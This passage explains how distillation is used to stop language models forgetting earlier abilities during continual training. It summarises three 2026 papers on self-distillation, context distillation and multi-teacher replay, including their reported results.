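In 2026 much of the work on distillation against forgetting concerned language models, whose reasoning or ability to follow instructions can deteriorate when they train on new material. Unlike a classifier that gains classes, a language model keeps the same vocabulary, so it has no new output units to outgrow the old ones and no boundary to learn between old and new classes. The aim is to preserve its behaviour on earlier kinds of prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the model generates an answer to a prompt, and training moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher, which is a copy of the model that is also given a worked example. LwF's teacher has no information about the new classes, but this teacher gets the new knowledge from the example and expresses it in the model's usual style, so one loss serves both learning and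 retention. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reduces computation by using existing text, so the model needn't generate answers during training. Compute limits also affect how well old knowledge is retained. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a model on five domains in turn and divided seven distillation steps per stage among the earlier domains. Every version ended 0.9 to 2.0 points below plain sequential training followed by a recovery stage, in which saved copies of the model served as teachers. Giving each earlier domain a fixed number of steps closed the gap but required more replay.
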